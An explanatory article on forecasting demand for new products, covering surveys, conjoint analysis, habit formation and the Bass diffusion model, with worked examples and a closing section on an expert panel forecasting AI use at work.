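Before a product goes on sale, forecasters can't compare towns with and without it, so most ask potential buyers what they would do. How far they can trust the answers depends on how closely the product resembles things people already use and how long the answers have to stay true.

### Purchase intentions

In the simplest survey, people read a description of a product and rate how likely they are to buy it. Many who say they will buy never do, so analysts usually scale the answers down based on a product whose sales they know. If 20 percent of respondents said they would buy a new kettle and 10 percent did, an analyst who finds that 30 percent say they would buy a new toaster might forecast that 15 percent will. This works if people exaggerate equally about both products, but it doesn't account for changes in what people want once they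 use the product.

Urban, Weinberg and Hauser (1994), in *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products*, report that surveys have been accurate for new variants and new brands that a written description can convey. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, saw no evidence that surveys of potential users' opinions about new telecommunications services "have any value at all". Both judgments may be right, because people asked about a new cereal have eaten cereal for years, whereas few people in the 1970s had used two-way cable television.

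### Conjoint analysis

In conjoint analysis, people choose repeatedly among described products, and the analyst infers from their choices how much weight each feature carries. Adding up the weights of a product's features gives its value, $V$. In the usual model, the probability that someone picks product $i$ from the products on offer is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

Suppose a household will buy one of two souring machines that are identical except that one does not smell. If the lack of smell has a weight of 0.7, the household picks the odorless machine with a probability of $e^{0.7}/(e^{0.7}+1)$, or 67 percent. If people who live with the ordinary machine stop noticing the smell, the weight might fall to 0.2 and the probability to 55 percent. An analyst who keeps using 0.7 is assuming that preferences about smell stay fixed.

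In *When do changes in consumer preferences make forecasts from choice-based conjoint models unreliable?* (2017), Meeran, Jahanbin and colleagues measured how much such weights change. They surveyed the same 161 people in March, June and September 2014. Each time, people chose among descriptions of mobile phones, laptops, televisions and fan heaters, or chose none. The researchers estimated separate weights for each round and used them to predict purchases of six real models of each product. They then treated the September predictions as the truth and measured how far the earlier predictions differed from them.

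The errors were larger for phones and laptops than for televisions and fan heaters. For phones and laptops, the March forecasts also missed by much more than the June ones. The table shows which feature's effect changed most between March and September. Meeran and colleagues measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of buying to the chance of not buying. The last column shows how a rise of that size would affect a product that people had a 20 percent chance of buying.

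| Product | Feature that changed most | Change in log-odds | A 20% chance of purchase would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Brand | 0.68 | 33% |
| Laptops | Brand | 0.59 | 31% |
| Televisions | Brand | 0.43 | 28% |
| Fan heaters | Price | 0.40 | 27% |

Even the fan heater figure is large enough to spoil a production plan. But for televisions and fan heaters, the weights as a whole differed significantly from their March values in June and not in September, so those changes look more like fluctuation than a lasting shift. The phone weights, however, kept moving away from their starting point. Every brand name gained appeal relative to an unbranded phone, while people's dislike of a short battery life hardly changed.

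Forecasts that assume constant preference weights are most likely to be wrong when a product's technology changes quickly, brands matter a lot and the survey is done many months before launch. Meeran and colleagues advise makers of such products to survey as late as they can, update often and forecast a range. For something like a fan heater, one early survey may be enough.

The study has no sales figures, so nobody knows whether the September answers would have predicted real purchases. Respondents did not have to buy anything, and they may have become more consistent with practice or careless through fatigue. They received no products to use, so answers can evidently shift within six months for reasons other than a product trial, which matters when measuring a trial's effect.

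### Products unlike anything people own

Marketing researchers call a product "really new" if it creates or transforms a category, as the Walkman and the personal computer did. Buyers have to learn what such a product is for and change how they behave. In experiments for *Measuring Preferences for Really New Products* (2003), Steve Hoeffler found that people were less certain how useful a really new product would be to them than how useful an improved version of a familiar one would be. Feurer, Hoeffler and colleagues review the research on the subject in *Consumers' Response to Really New Products* (2021).

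People can judge a better phone camera by remembering photographs that came out badly, but people asked about the first Walkman had to imagine going for a run with concert-hall sound, which they had no memory of wanting. Conjoint analysis does not help much with products like the Walkman, because it can only weigh features that respondents can picture using.

People's concerns also change as a purchase gets closer. Castaño, Sujan and colleagues (2008), in *Managing Consumer Uncertainty in the Adoption of New Products*, found that people were more concerned about whether they would get the benefits, including symbolic ones, when adoption was far off, and about switching costs and emotional strain when it was near. An early survey may therefore find enthusiasm that fades before the launch, as buyers start to think about the trouble of switching.

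### Simulating the future

Urban and his co-authors used a method called information acceleration to give respondents the knowledge that buyers will have later. In 1991 they used it to test a two-seat electric car that a large manufacturer was considering for 1995. They asked 284 people in Los Angeles to imagine that it was 1995, and showed them mock newspaper articles about pollution and charging facilities. Respondents could then use a computer to walk around the car, question a salesperson, read reviews and watch actors playing other consumers, in any order and for as long as they liked. Finally, they drove a petrol car converted to electric power.

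The researchers checked the method by running similar simulations with other respondents for petrol cars already on sale. It overestimated sales of the Toyota Celica by 10 percent. To isolate the effect of the imagined future, they showed the small Geo Metro to one group in the 1995 setting and to another in the present-day 1991 setting. The estimated probability of purchase was 0.19 in the first group and 0.15 in the second, a difference of about 26 percent. The researchers could not tell whether people really would want small cars more in 1995 or whether the articles about pollution had prompted virtuous answers, so the managers treated half of the increase as genuine. The managers concluded that the electric car would not be profitable and delayed it.

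In its forecast, the firm still assumed that preferences would stay fixed. It allowed for growth in awareness of the car and in charging facilities, but used one constant figure for the share of people who would consider an electric car. The sample excluded anyone who rejected the idea, so the firm in effect assumed that those people would still reject it after their neighbours had driven electric cars for years.

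Urban and colleagues had some success with more ordinary products. Their forecast for a new camera was within 10 percent of actual sales after 18 months, and people rated a sports car about the same after visiting a computer showroom as after seeing the real car. They acknowledged that they had no way yet to validate the imagined future. A typical study cost $100,000 to $300,000, although they expected cheaper computing to lower the cost. A later paper, *Information acceleration to improve strategic management decisions*, describes a similar test of another future electric vehicle with 121 customers. It argues that ordinary surveys fail for such products because people have no established analogies for them.

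The method suits products whose appeal depends on information or circumstances that today's buyers lack. It is less suited to products that people need to use for a while to know whether they like them. A test drive shows how an electric car accelerates, but not whether its owner will still mind plugging it in after six months. Urban and his co-authors similarly thought people should use a radically new keyboard for a week or more before judging it.

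| Method | What the forecaster assumes will stay the same | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase intentions | How people rank the product from a description | New variants or brands of familiar products |
| Conjoint analysis | The weight people give each feature | New combinations of familiar features, shortly before launch |
| Information acceleration | What people want once they have the later information | Products whose appeal depends on future conditions |
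| Exposure trial, in which randomly chosen people use the product for a time | What people want at the end of the trial | Products that people have to live with before they can judge them |

### An unforeseen habit

A forecaster could try to avoid paying for a trial by asking people how using a product would change them. Acland and Levy (2013), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, tested such predictions with 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they had never gone to a gym regularly. They offered each person $25 to go once. They also offered a randomly chosen group $100 to go twice a week for the next four weeks, and 80 percent of that group did. Before and after those four weeks, everyone predicted how often they would go in later weeks.

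In the two months after the payments stopped, people in the $100 group went to the gym 0.256 more times a week than the comparison group, roughly double the average attendance. Most of the increase came from a minority. Eight of the 54 people in the $100 group went at least one more time a week than the researchers would otherwise have expected, compared with 3 of the 57 in the comparison group. After the winter break, the difference had almost disappeared. The decline suggests that the increase came from habit, since people would not have forgotten how to use a gym in four weeks.

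The participants seem not to have foreseen the habit. Both groups lowered their predictions over the four weeks, but the $100 group's fell by 0.394 visits a week less, perhaps because going to the gym had taught them that they would go more. Acland and Levy estimate that about a third of the group formed a habit, which affected them as much as a payment of $2.60 a visit would. Their earlier predictions had implied a habit worth less than 25 cents. The evidence is fairly fragile. The difference in predictions was not significant for weeks in which people also had to consider a payment for attending, and the rise in attendance was significant only when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics.

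The participants also made a larger mistake in the opposite direction. Before the four weeks, both groups predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they later made, and afterwards they still predicted 2 to 4 times as many. Acland and Levy attribute this mainly to overconfidence about self-control. A forecaster who knew only about projection bias would have raised these predictions to account for the habit participants would form, which would have made the predictions even less accurate.

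### The "end of history illusion"

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argued that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. In one of its studies, 7,130 adults named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some of them said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and the others said whether each would be the same in ten years. People expected fewer changes than people ten years older remembered. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 on average for a concert in the coming week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

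Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had compared some people's expectations with other people's memories instead of following how anyone actually changed. He also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people know what became of an old favourite band and may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone who scores 50 on a scale of extraversion may expect to move 15 points in ten years without knowing in which direction. Her best single guess is still 50, so she appears to predict no change. Big Think applies the objection to the questions about favourites. Suppose she thinks that each of her five favourites has a 30 percent chance of changing. She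 expects 1.5 changes on average, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 83 \text{ percent.}$$

But each favourite is more likely to stay the same than to change, so she answers "the same" five times.

The study's supplement supports this objection. Respondents answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers later reduced to "same" or "different". The standardized effect was 0.06 on the original scale and 0.19 after the simplification. Much of the published effect may therefore come from discarding people's uncertainty, though some of it probably remains. When the researchers asked 1,163 other people how much they had changed or would change overall, which avoids Ellenberg's problem, people again expected less change than they remembered.

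Studies that follow the same people give mixed results. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, the students underestimated how much their personalities, values and quiz scores would change, largely because few expected to get worse. But people's answers vary somewhat from week to week even when they haven't changed, which inflates the measured change. The pattern did not hold for a ten-question personality test, which had given more consistent results than the five-question version when other people took each test twice within two weeks.

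Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same long-running American survey of life satisfaction. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) found that people's satisfaction changed more, on average, than they had predicted. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) replied that only 36 percent of people had expected too little change, while 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had expected too much. Both findings can be true because more people expected too little change than too much, but they were not a majority. Neither team studied preferences for products. The gym experiment is small but a better guide for forecasters, because it measured how a particular activity changed people's later behaviour.

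### Signs that an answer will not last

Four features of a survey should make a forecaster doubt that its answers will survive the arrival of the product.

- **Respondents have never used the product or anything like it.** Their answers describe a guess about an experience, and a few weeks of use may replace the guess.
- **The answers move with the wording or setting.** Noll's polls about seeing and being seen on video calls are an example. People who answer like this may not have a settled preference yet.
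- **The product carries a stigma.** People may hide what they want or avoid finding out. The stigma can fade quickly once many others use the product, as it did with remote work.
- **Users and non-users give very different answers.** Use may have changed the users' wants, in which case the non-users' answers may change too.

The last sign is ambiguous because the keenest people usually buy first, and a forecaster who assumes that later users will be like them can be badly wrong. Suppose 10 of the 200 households that borrowed a souring machine had said beforehand that they would buy one, and 9 of them did. Of the other 190, 71 bought one, or 37 percent. If the firm had put the machine on sale without lending it first, only the keen households would have bought it. A forecaster who interviewed them a year later would have found that 90 percent wanted to keep using it, and might have expected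 18,000 buyers in the town of 20,000 households, instead of the 8,000 that the trial suggests.

Acland and Levy avoided this problem by recruiting people who did not go to the gym, whereas the electric car's manufacturer made it worse by leaving out people who rejected the idea.

### Asking before and after a trial

Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* recommends giving people a trial version when they cannot anticipate their own preferences. A trial is most informative if the forecaster also asks what people want before it starts:

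1. Draw a random sample of the people the forecast covers, including those who dislike the idea. Ask whether they would buy the product at a stated price, and what they expect to answer after using it.
2. Lend the product to a randomly chosen half.
3. When the novelty has worn off, ask both halves the original question again in the same words. If possible, make some of the offers real.
4. Take the product back, wait a few months and ask again, to help tell a habit from learning.
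5. Report the share who would buy, how far it moved, and how far it moved among people who did not have the product.

Elton adds that a trial of a communication service needs enough participants for people to have someone to contact, and that the people who judge the trial should not be those whose job is to make it succeed. Participants may also be unwilling to reorganize their lives around something they expect to lose. A successful trial does not guarantee wide adoption. A two-way cable service for older people in Reading, Pennsylvania, continued long after its research grant ended, but the technology did not spread.

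Suppose the firm had followed this procedure with the souring machine, using 200 more households for comparison.

| | Would buy at the start | Would buy a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 households with a borrowed machine | 10 (5%) | 80 (40%) | +35 points |
| 200 households without one | 10 (5%) | 16 (8%) | +3 points |

The firm should report both that 40 percent of households would buy a machine after using one for a year and that this use accounts for about 32 points of the rise. If it considered only the 40 percent, the firm could build a factory for 8,000 customers, even though most of those households would not want a machine until they had used one for a while.

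## Building a forecast in which use changes demand

The souring-machine trial shows how many households would buy a machine after a year of use. The firm may also need to know how much owners will use their machines in later years and how many households will own one by then. A forecaster can estimate both with a two-part model, in which past use can affect how much each person uses a product and how many people take it up.

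### How much each person uses

Suppose a company launches an app and tracks how many minutes a day people spend on it, month by month. A user's daily time in a given month is

$$x = a + g h.$$

Here $a$ is the time the user would spend without any habit, given the app's price and quality. The habit stock, $h$, is a running total of past use that fades over time, and $g$ is the number of minutes that each unit of the stock adds to present use. If $g$ is negative, people tire of the app as they use it. Each month a share $d$ of the stock fades and the month's use adds to it:

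$$h_{\text{next}} = (1 - d)h + x.$$

A forecaster who assumes that preferences stay fixed sets $g$ at zero and expects $a$ minutes a day for as long as the price and quality stay the same. The table shows what happens when $g$ is not zero, with $a = 10$ and $d = 0.5$.

| Month | Habit stock, if $g = 0.3$ | Minutes a day | Habit stock, if $g = -0.2$ | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
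| 2 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 15.4 | 13 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| Settled | 50 | 25 | 14.3 | 7.1 |

Use settles when the amount of the stock that fades each month, $dh$, equals the amount that use adds, $x$. The stock is then $x/d$, and putting this into the first equation gives

$$x = \frac{a}{1 - g/d}.$$

With $g = 0.3$ this is $10/0.4 = 25$ minutes, and with $g = -0.2$ it is $10/1.4$, or about 7.1.

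A one-month trial would find 10 minutes of use a day for both apps. As a forecast of lasting use, that is 60 percent too low for the app people grow attached to and 40 percent too high for the one they tire of. A second month would show the direction of the change but not its full size. How long a trial must run also depends on the habit, because use of the app people tire of gets more than 90 percent of the way to its settled level within two months, while use of the other app takes 11 months to get that far. A short trial is therefore better for identifying fads than for finding products that people slowly come to rely on.

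The settled level is sensitive to $g$. Use settles at 20 minutes if $g$ is 0.25 and at 33 minutes if $g$ is 0.35. Once $g$ reaches $d$, predicted use grows without end. The straight-line equation no longer applies then, because the minutes in a day are limited, so a forecaster who expects a strong habit needs to add a ceiling on daily use.

The model predicts how much people will use a technology, not how much they benefit from it. *Healthy Habits* (Rabin, 2011) defines an activity as habit-forming if having done more of it in the past raises the benefit of doing a little more now. This can be true even when past use has made the person worse off overall, as with a smoker who enjoys cigarettes less than before but finds it more painful to go without. This is a particular concern with AI companions, which people could feel more driven to use even as they enjoy them less.

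### What users expect of themselves

A company could skip the long trial and ask new users how much they will use the app in a year. Projection bias makes their answers less useful, but the bias follows a pattern. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They write a person's prediction as a weighted average:

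$$\text{predicted utility} = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, \text{future state}) + \alpha\,u(c, \text{present state}).$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction the person gets from consuming an amount $c$, and the "state" is anything that shifts tastes, such as hunger or a habit stock. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 0 predicts correctly, and someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 expects no change in tastes.

A new user of the app has no habit stock and spends 10 minutes a day on it. With the settled stock of 50, she will spend 25. If her $\alpha$ is 0.5, she predicts

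$$0.5 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 10 = 17.5 \text{ minutes.}$$

The weights on satisfaction also apply to minutes if satisfaction takes the simplest form that produces the straight-line equation for use. She correctly expects to use the app more but foresees only half of the increase. If she were going to tire of it instead, she would predict about 8.6 minutes, but the true figure would be 7.1.

Much of the evidence for the formula comes from temporary states. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Of the workers who were hungry and expected to be hungry again, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 percent of those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten the next time too. Among hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full, 42 percent did,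 so they allowed for most, but not all, of the 52-point difference. Treating these shares as predictions gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.3 for this group. It gives about 0.4 for full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry, 56 percent of whom chose the unhealthy snack.

People make similar mistakes about lasting changes. People without kidney disease guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while patients rated it 0.56. Noise may be an exception to this pattern, because people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated.

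The formula can be used in reverse to estimate future use from what people predict, but the estimate depends heavily on $\alpha$. If the new user predicts 17.5 minutes, her estimated future use is about 21 minutes if her $\alpha$ is 0.3, 25 if it is 0.5, and 35 if it is 0.7. A forecaster can't simply borrow $\alpha$ from the snack experiment, since Loewenstein and colleagues call it too restrictive to assume that the bias is equally strong for every kind of state. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the direction of the error than for correcting it.

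### A measured habit

People who like an app may use it heavily from the start, so heavy past use does not prove a habit. Measuring $g$ requires changing some people's use for a reason unrelated to their tastes, then observing how much they use the app once that reason is gone.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, did this with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut over a three-week period, and announced this bonus three weeks before it began. Separately, they gave a randomly chosen 60 percent a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps.

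The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues fitted a habit stock to these numbers. They wrote the equations slightly differently, but in the notation used here $g$ is about 0.34 and $d$ about 0.70 for each three-week period. The first period after the bonus then works out as

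$$0.34 \times 56 = 19 \text{ minutes,}$$

and the second, when 30 percent of the first effect on the stock remains, as

$$0.34 \times (19 + 0.30 \times 56) = 12 \text{ minutes.}$$

This match is not evidence for the model, because the researchers chose two numbers, $g$ and $d$, to reproduce two results. A third period could have tested the model, which predicts a difference of about 8 minutes for that period, but the experiment had ended by then. With these values, habit roughly doubles settled use. In the researchers' own simulation, removing habit formation would cut 75 of the 153 minutes.

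Participants foresaw the habit surprisingly well. They expected the bonus to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and they correctly predicted that some of the reduction would last. But they hardly acted on this knowledge. Someone who fully accounts for a habit would start cutting back before the bonus begins, to make the later reduction easier. The researchers calculated that such people would have cut 16 minutes a day in advance, but the group cut only about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. The corresponding $\alpha$ is about 0.9, which means that people behaved as though they accounted for only a tenth of the habit.

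A forecaster should therefore be more careful about inferring people's future wants from their current choices than about asking them directly, at least when they know the product. These participants had used social media for years, whereas people in the gym experiment were new to regular exercise and seem not to have foreseen the habit even when asked.

The time-limit tool provided a measure of self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Although setting a limit was optional, the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues estimate that in the long run, as lower use weakens the habit, removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of the total. A forecast of screen time that is accurate under today's phone settings could therefore be far too high if good limiting tools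 became common.

The 31 percent estimate depends more on the model than the measured effects do. If weakening habits amplified the effect of the limits, it should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. The sample was also not representative of Americans, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when most participants had more free time than usual.

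It is also unclear what the habit stock consists of. Allcott and colleagues mention that people may learn about the apps and then forget, or that online friendships may fade when people neglect them. Either could produce the same figures without any change in preferences. The experiment also measured what happens when existing users cut back, so using its $g$ to predict how newcomers' use will grow assumes that habits form the same way they fade.

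### How many people take it up

The usual tool for forecasting the number of users is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that have followed. In yearly steps, the original is

$$\text{new adopters} = \left(p + q\,\frac{N}{m}\right)(m - N).$$

$N$ is the number of people who have already adopted the product, and $m$ is the market potential, the number who will ever adopt it. The second bracket is the number who have yet to adopt, and the first is the chance that each of them adopts this year. That chance has a constant part, $p$, for people who adopt without regard to others, and a part scaled by $q$ that grows with the number of adopters, for people who imitate. Sales typically start slowly, speed up as more people imitate, and slow down as fewer people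 are left to adopt.

Imitation, represented by $q$, affects only when people adopt the product. Someone outside the market potential, $m$, will never buy it, however many friends have one, and everyone inside $m$ eventually will. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, list constant market potential first among the model's key assumptions. If the forecaster sets $m$ by asking people who have never used the product, the forecast assumes that their preferences will stay fixed.

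To remove it, let adoption raise the potential. Suppose that 20 people in every 100 would adopt a product before anyone has it, and that every two adopters bring one more person into the market. With $N$ as the number of adopters per 100 people,

$$m = 20 + 0.5N.$$

Adoption ends when everyone in the market has adopted ($N = m$), which happens at $20/(1 - 0.5) = 40$ adopters, not 20. The table shows both versions with $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.4$.

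| End of year | Adopters per 100 people, fixed potential | Adopters per 100 people, moving potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| 15 | 19.7 | 32.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 37.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | 40 |

After five years the two versions differ by 0.2 adopters per 100 people, a gap no ordinary survey could detect, but one version ends with twice as many adopters as the other. Early sales therefore provide almost no evidence about which version is right.

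The errors in the two parts of the forecast also multiply. A forecaster who treats both the potential and the habit as fixed might predict that 20 people in 100 will each use the app for 10 minutes a day, or 200 minutes in total. If 40 people use it for 25 minutes each, the actual total is 1,000 minutes, five times the forecast.

The market potential $m$ can change while preferences stay fixed. Lilien and colleagues mention versions in which $m$ grows because prices fall or the target population expands. *Forecasting* (2020) describes a version by Renato Guseo and Mariangela Guidolin in which $m$ depends on how far knowledge of the product has spread. *Modeling competition between two pharmaceutical drugs using innovation diffusion models* (2016) explains that nobody can adopt a product without having heard of it, so awareness limits the market at any given time.

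A fixed market potential worked badly for smartphones. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021) fitted the Bass model to their worldwide spread with a constant potential $m$ and with three kinds of moving $m$. The constant version's drawback was that it predicted sales would level off. All three moving versions fitted the data slightly better and predicted better. This is good evidence against a constant potential, but it doesn't show much about whether tastes changed, because phones also became cheaper and more useful over the same period.

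### A fixed-potential forecast that worked

In 1992 Bass and his colleagues forecast how many Americans would subscribe to satellite television in the five years after its launch. The service, DIRECTV, began in 1994. They used the Bass model with a fixed potential, and took its parameters partly from what potential customers said they would do and partly from "guessing by analogy", which means using the history of similar products. In their 2001 account, *DIRECTV*, they judged the forecast "quite good" when compared with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

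This success needs explaining, because stated intentions and a fixed potential can both bring the fixed-preference assumption into a forecast. One reason is that people already knew the product. Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes* describes the new feature in 1994 as a dish as small as 18 inches across that brought in many channels without a cable subscription, but people were already used to watching many channels. Schaeffler's *U.S. DBS Subscriber Growth* (2000) reports that almost 75 million American households, about three-quarters of those with a set, paid for television by the start of 2000. TIME's *Cable Gets Dished* reported that 28 percent of the early dish buyers were cable subscribers. Any effect of cable on people's tastes had therefore mostly happened before the forecasters asked about their intentions.

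Analogies helped too, because an earlier product's sales history already includes any effect that owning it had on people's wants. A forecaster who takes $p$ and $q$ from that history captures some of this effect without modeling it.

The forecast also ended before the market potential mattered much. *Forecasting Market Demand for Mobile Broadcast Services in Finland* (Kivirinta, Ali-Vehmas and colleagues, 2004) cites the Bass team's estimate that 16 percent of American television households would eventually adopt DIRECTV. By January 2000, all satellite services together had reached only 12 percent. As in the table above, versions with fixed and moving potentials can agree closely for years while sales are well below the potential. The five-year success is therefore evidence that the forecasters had the speed of adoption about right, but it is weak evidence on whether the potential was constant.

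A 1999 law made satellite television more competitive in cities and suburbs, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Nobody setting the potential in 1992 could have relied on this change.

Even eight years of sales data left the eventual number of DIRECTV subscribers uncertain. Kivirinta and colleagues fitted the Bass model to the company's subscriptions from 1994 to 2002 in two ways. Fixing the market potential at 16 percent of households gave a limit of 17.3 million subscribers, 35 percent higher than the 12.8 million they got by estimating it from the data. Yet their parameters imply similar totals for the end of 2002, about 10.0 million and 10.4 million respectively. The actual number was 11.2 million.

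The satellite forecast was a single case, and the people who made it also evaluated it. Analysts quoted in TIME around the launch, apparently without any such model, expected 8 to 10 million customers by 2000. The total was about 12 million, so they were also fairly close.

### Fitting the model

A forecaster has to estimate $a$, $g$ and $d$ for each user, and how strongly adoption raises the potential. Each estimate needs different evidence.

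A forecaster can estimate $a$, the level without habit, from new users in their first weeks, once they know how the product works. This level should vary with price, and the company can measure that effect by offering a discount to randomly chosen people. Estimating $g$ and $d$ requires a trial that follows people for several periods and then interrupts their use, as the bonus did in *Digital Addiction*. Three periods of use would be enough to calculate all three numbers if nothing else affected use, but people's use varies for many other reasons, so a forecaster needs more periods or a great many people.

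Using the average $g$ for everyone can make a forecast too low. Suppose half of an app's users form no habit and stay at 10 minutes a day, while the other half have a $g$ of 0.4 and end up at 50. The true average is 30 minutes, but a forecaster who used the average $g$ of 0.2 would predict about 17. Most of the increase in the gym experiment came from a minority, so the habit is worth estimating separately for light and heavy users.

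A trial with individual households cannot show how adopters affect people who have not adopted. The souring-machine firm could measure this effect by lending machines to most households on some randomly chosen streets and to few on others, then asking the households without machines whether they wanted one. The difference between the two groups of streets would show how much the potential grows with adoption. The 40 percent who wanted a machine after a year's loan would be the wrong figure here, because most people who live near an owner never get a year of practice.

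Where no trial is possible, forecasters must work from sales. Lilien and colleagues say that estimating $m$, $p$ and $q$ together takes at least four observations. They recommend taking $m$ from an outside source, such as a survey of long-term intentions, and fitting only $p$ and $q$. This is sensible for a product like satellite television. For a product people have never experienced, a survey gives the potential before use, so a forecaster should treat it as the starting value of $m$, not the final one.

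### Testing it

The main danger of letting preferences change is that a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any history, so adding a habit and a moving potential to a failed forecast will nearly always make it look right in hindsight. Suppose use of the app rises from 10 minutes to 13 and then 15.4. A habit with $g = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$ fits exactly, but so does a model with no habit in which $a$ rises every month because the company keeps cutting the price. In the first model, use will go on rising to 25 minutes, while in the second it will stop rising at 15.4 when the price cuts stop.

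Statistical tests offer some protection. The smartphone study used an F-test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. But its main test was prediction, which is harder to pass by adding parameters. Gentry (2003), in *Forecasting Consumer Adoption of Technological Innovation*, likewise tested separately how well models fitted past data and how well they forecast, using eight consumer products, including satellite receivers. He noted that researchers generally agree that no single model of adoption is best in every situation.

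A forecaster can run such a test on any product with a long enough record:

1. Divide the record in two. With ten years of data, fit the models to the first six and keep the last four aside.
2. Fit a fixed version, in which $g$ is zero and $m$ is constant, and a moving version. Give both the same prices and the same information about where the product was available.
3. Write down both forecasts for the last four years before looking at the data, and do not adjust them afterwards.
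4. Compare the errors. Keep the moving version only if it predicts better, not merely if it fits the first six years better.
5. Repeat with other cut-off dates and similar products, because one version can win once by luck.

If neither version does better, the forecaster should keep both. This will be common early on, when the record is too short to tell them apart. Choosing the fixed version just because it is simpler would be a mistake, since setting $g$ to zero is as much an assumption about people as setting it to 0.3.

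### Presenting the result

The table below gives a range for the app, because a single number wouldn't show how much the forecast depends on the habit and the potential. In the low case, $g$ is 0.25 and each adopter adds 0.4 to the potential. In the high case, $g$ is 0.35 and each adopter adds 0.6.

| Version | Adopters per 100 people | Minutes a day per adopter | Total minutes a day per 100 people |
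|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Changing, low | 33 | 20 | 667 |
| Changing, central | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Changing, high | 50 | 33 | 1,667 |

The high case is further from the central one than the low case, because habits and adoption are both self-reinforcing. The range is wide even though neither input varies by more than a fifth. Kivirinta and colleagues found the same with a simpler model, where moderate uncertainty about three parameters produced a large range of outcomes. They asked whether adding price and advertising would improve their forecast or only widen the range, though a wider range can still be an improvement if the narrower one came from assuming the answer.

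The forecaster should state the chance of failure separately. In the Bass model, a product always reaches its potential, and as Lilien and colleagues point out, forecasters usually take $p$ and $q$ from products that succeeded. If half of similar apps fail, the forecast should give a 50 percent chance of almost no use and a 50 percent chance of a result in the table. Averaging the two would give a figure that nobody expects.

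Saying when the two versions will diverge also helps. In the adoption example, both predict about 6 adopters per 100 people in the fifth year, but by the tenth the fixed version predicts 16 and the other 20. A company that has to build a data centre in year five could start with one large enough for the demand the fixed version predicts, on land with room for a second.

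## Forecasting how widely AI will be used

Many forecasts of AI use give a single figure for a date several years away without considering what users will want by then. One of the most careful comes from a standing panel of experts, whose median forecast in 2025 was that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, would assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030. As with television and online shopping, forecasters have to allow for better products, lower prices and wider access before concluding that people have come to want AI more.

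### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, launched an expert panel on AI in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute put the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the public.

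Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background data and a rule for settling the answer. For most quantities, panelists give a lower figure, an upper figure and a median, which they think the result is equally likely to land above or below. They also explain their reasons. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. Of those who answered, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Giving this group less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

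As quoted on the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the work-hours question will be resolved using a future edition of a national survey of workers, or a similar study. It is therefore easier to score than questions in which panelists predict what the panel will later say. Readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported one such question, and the institute revised the report.

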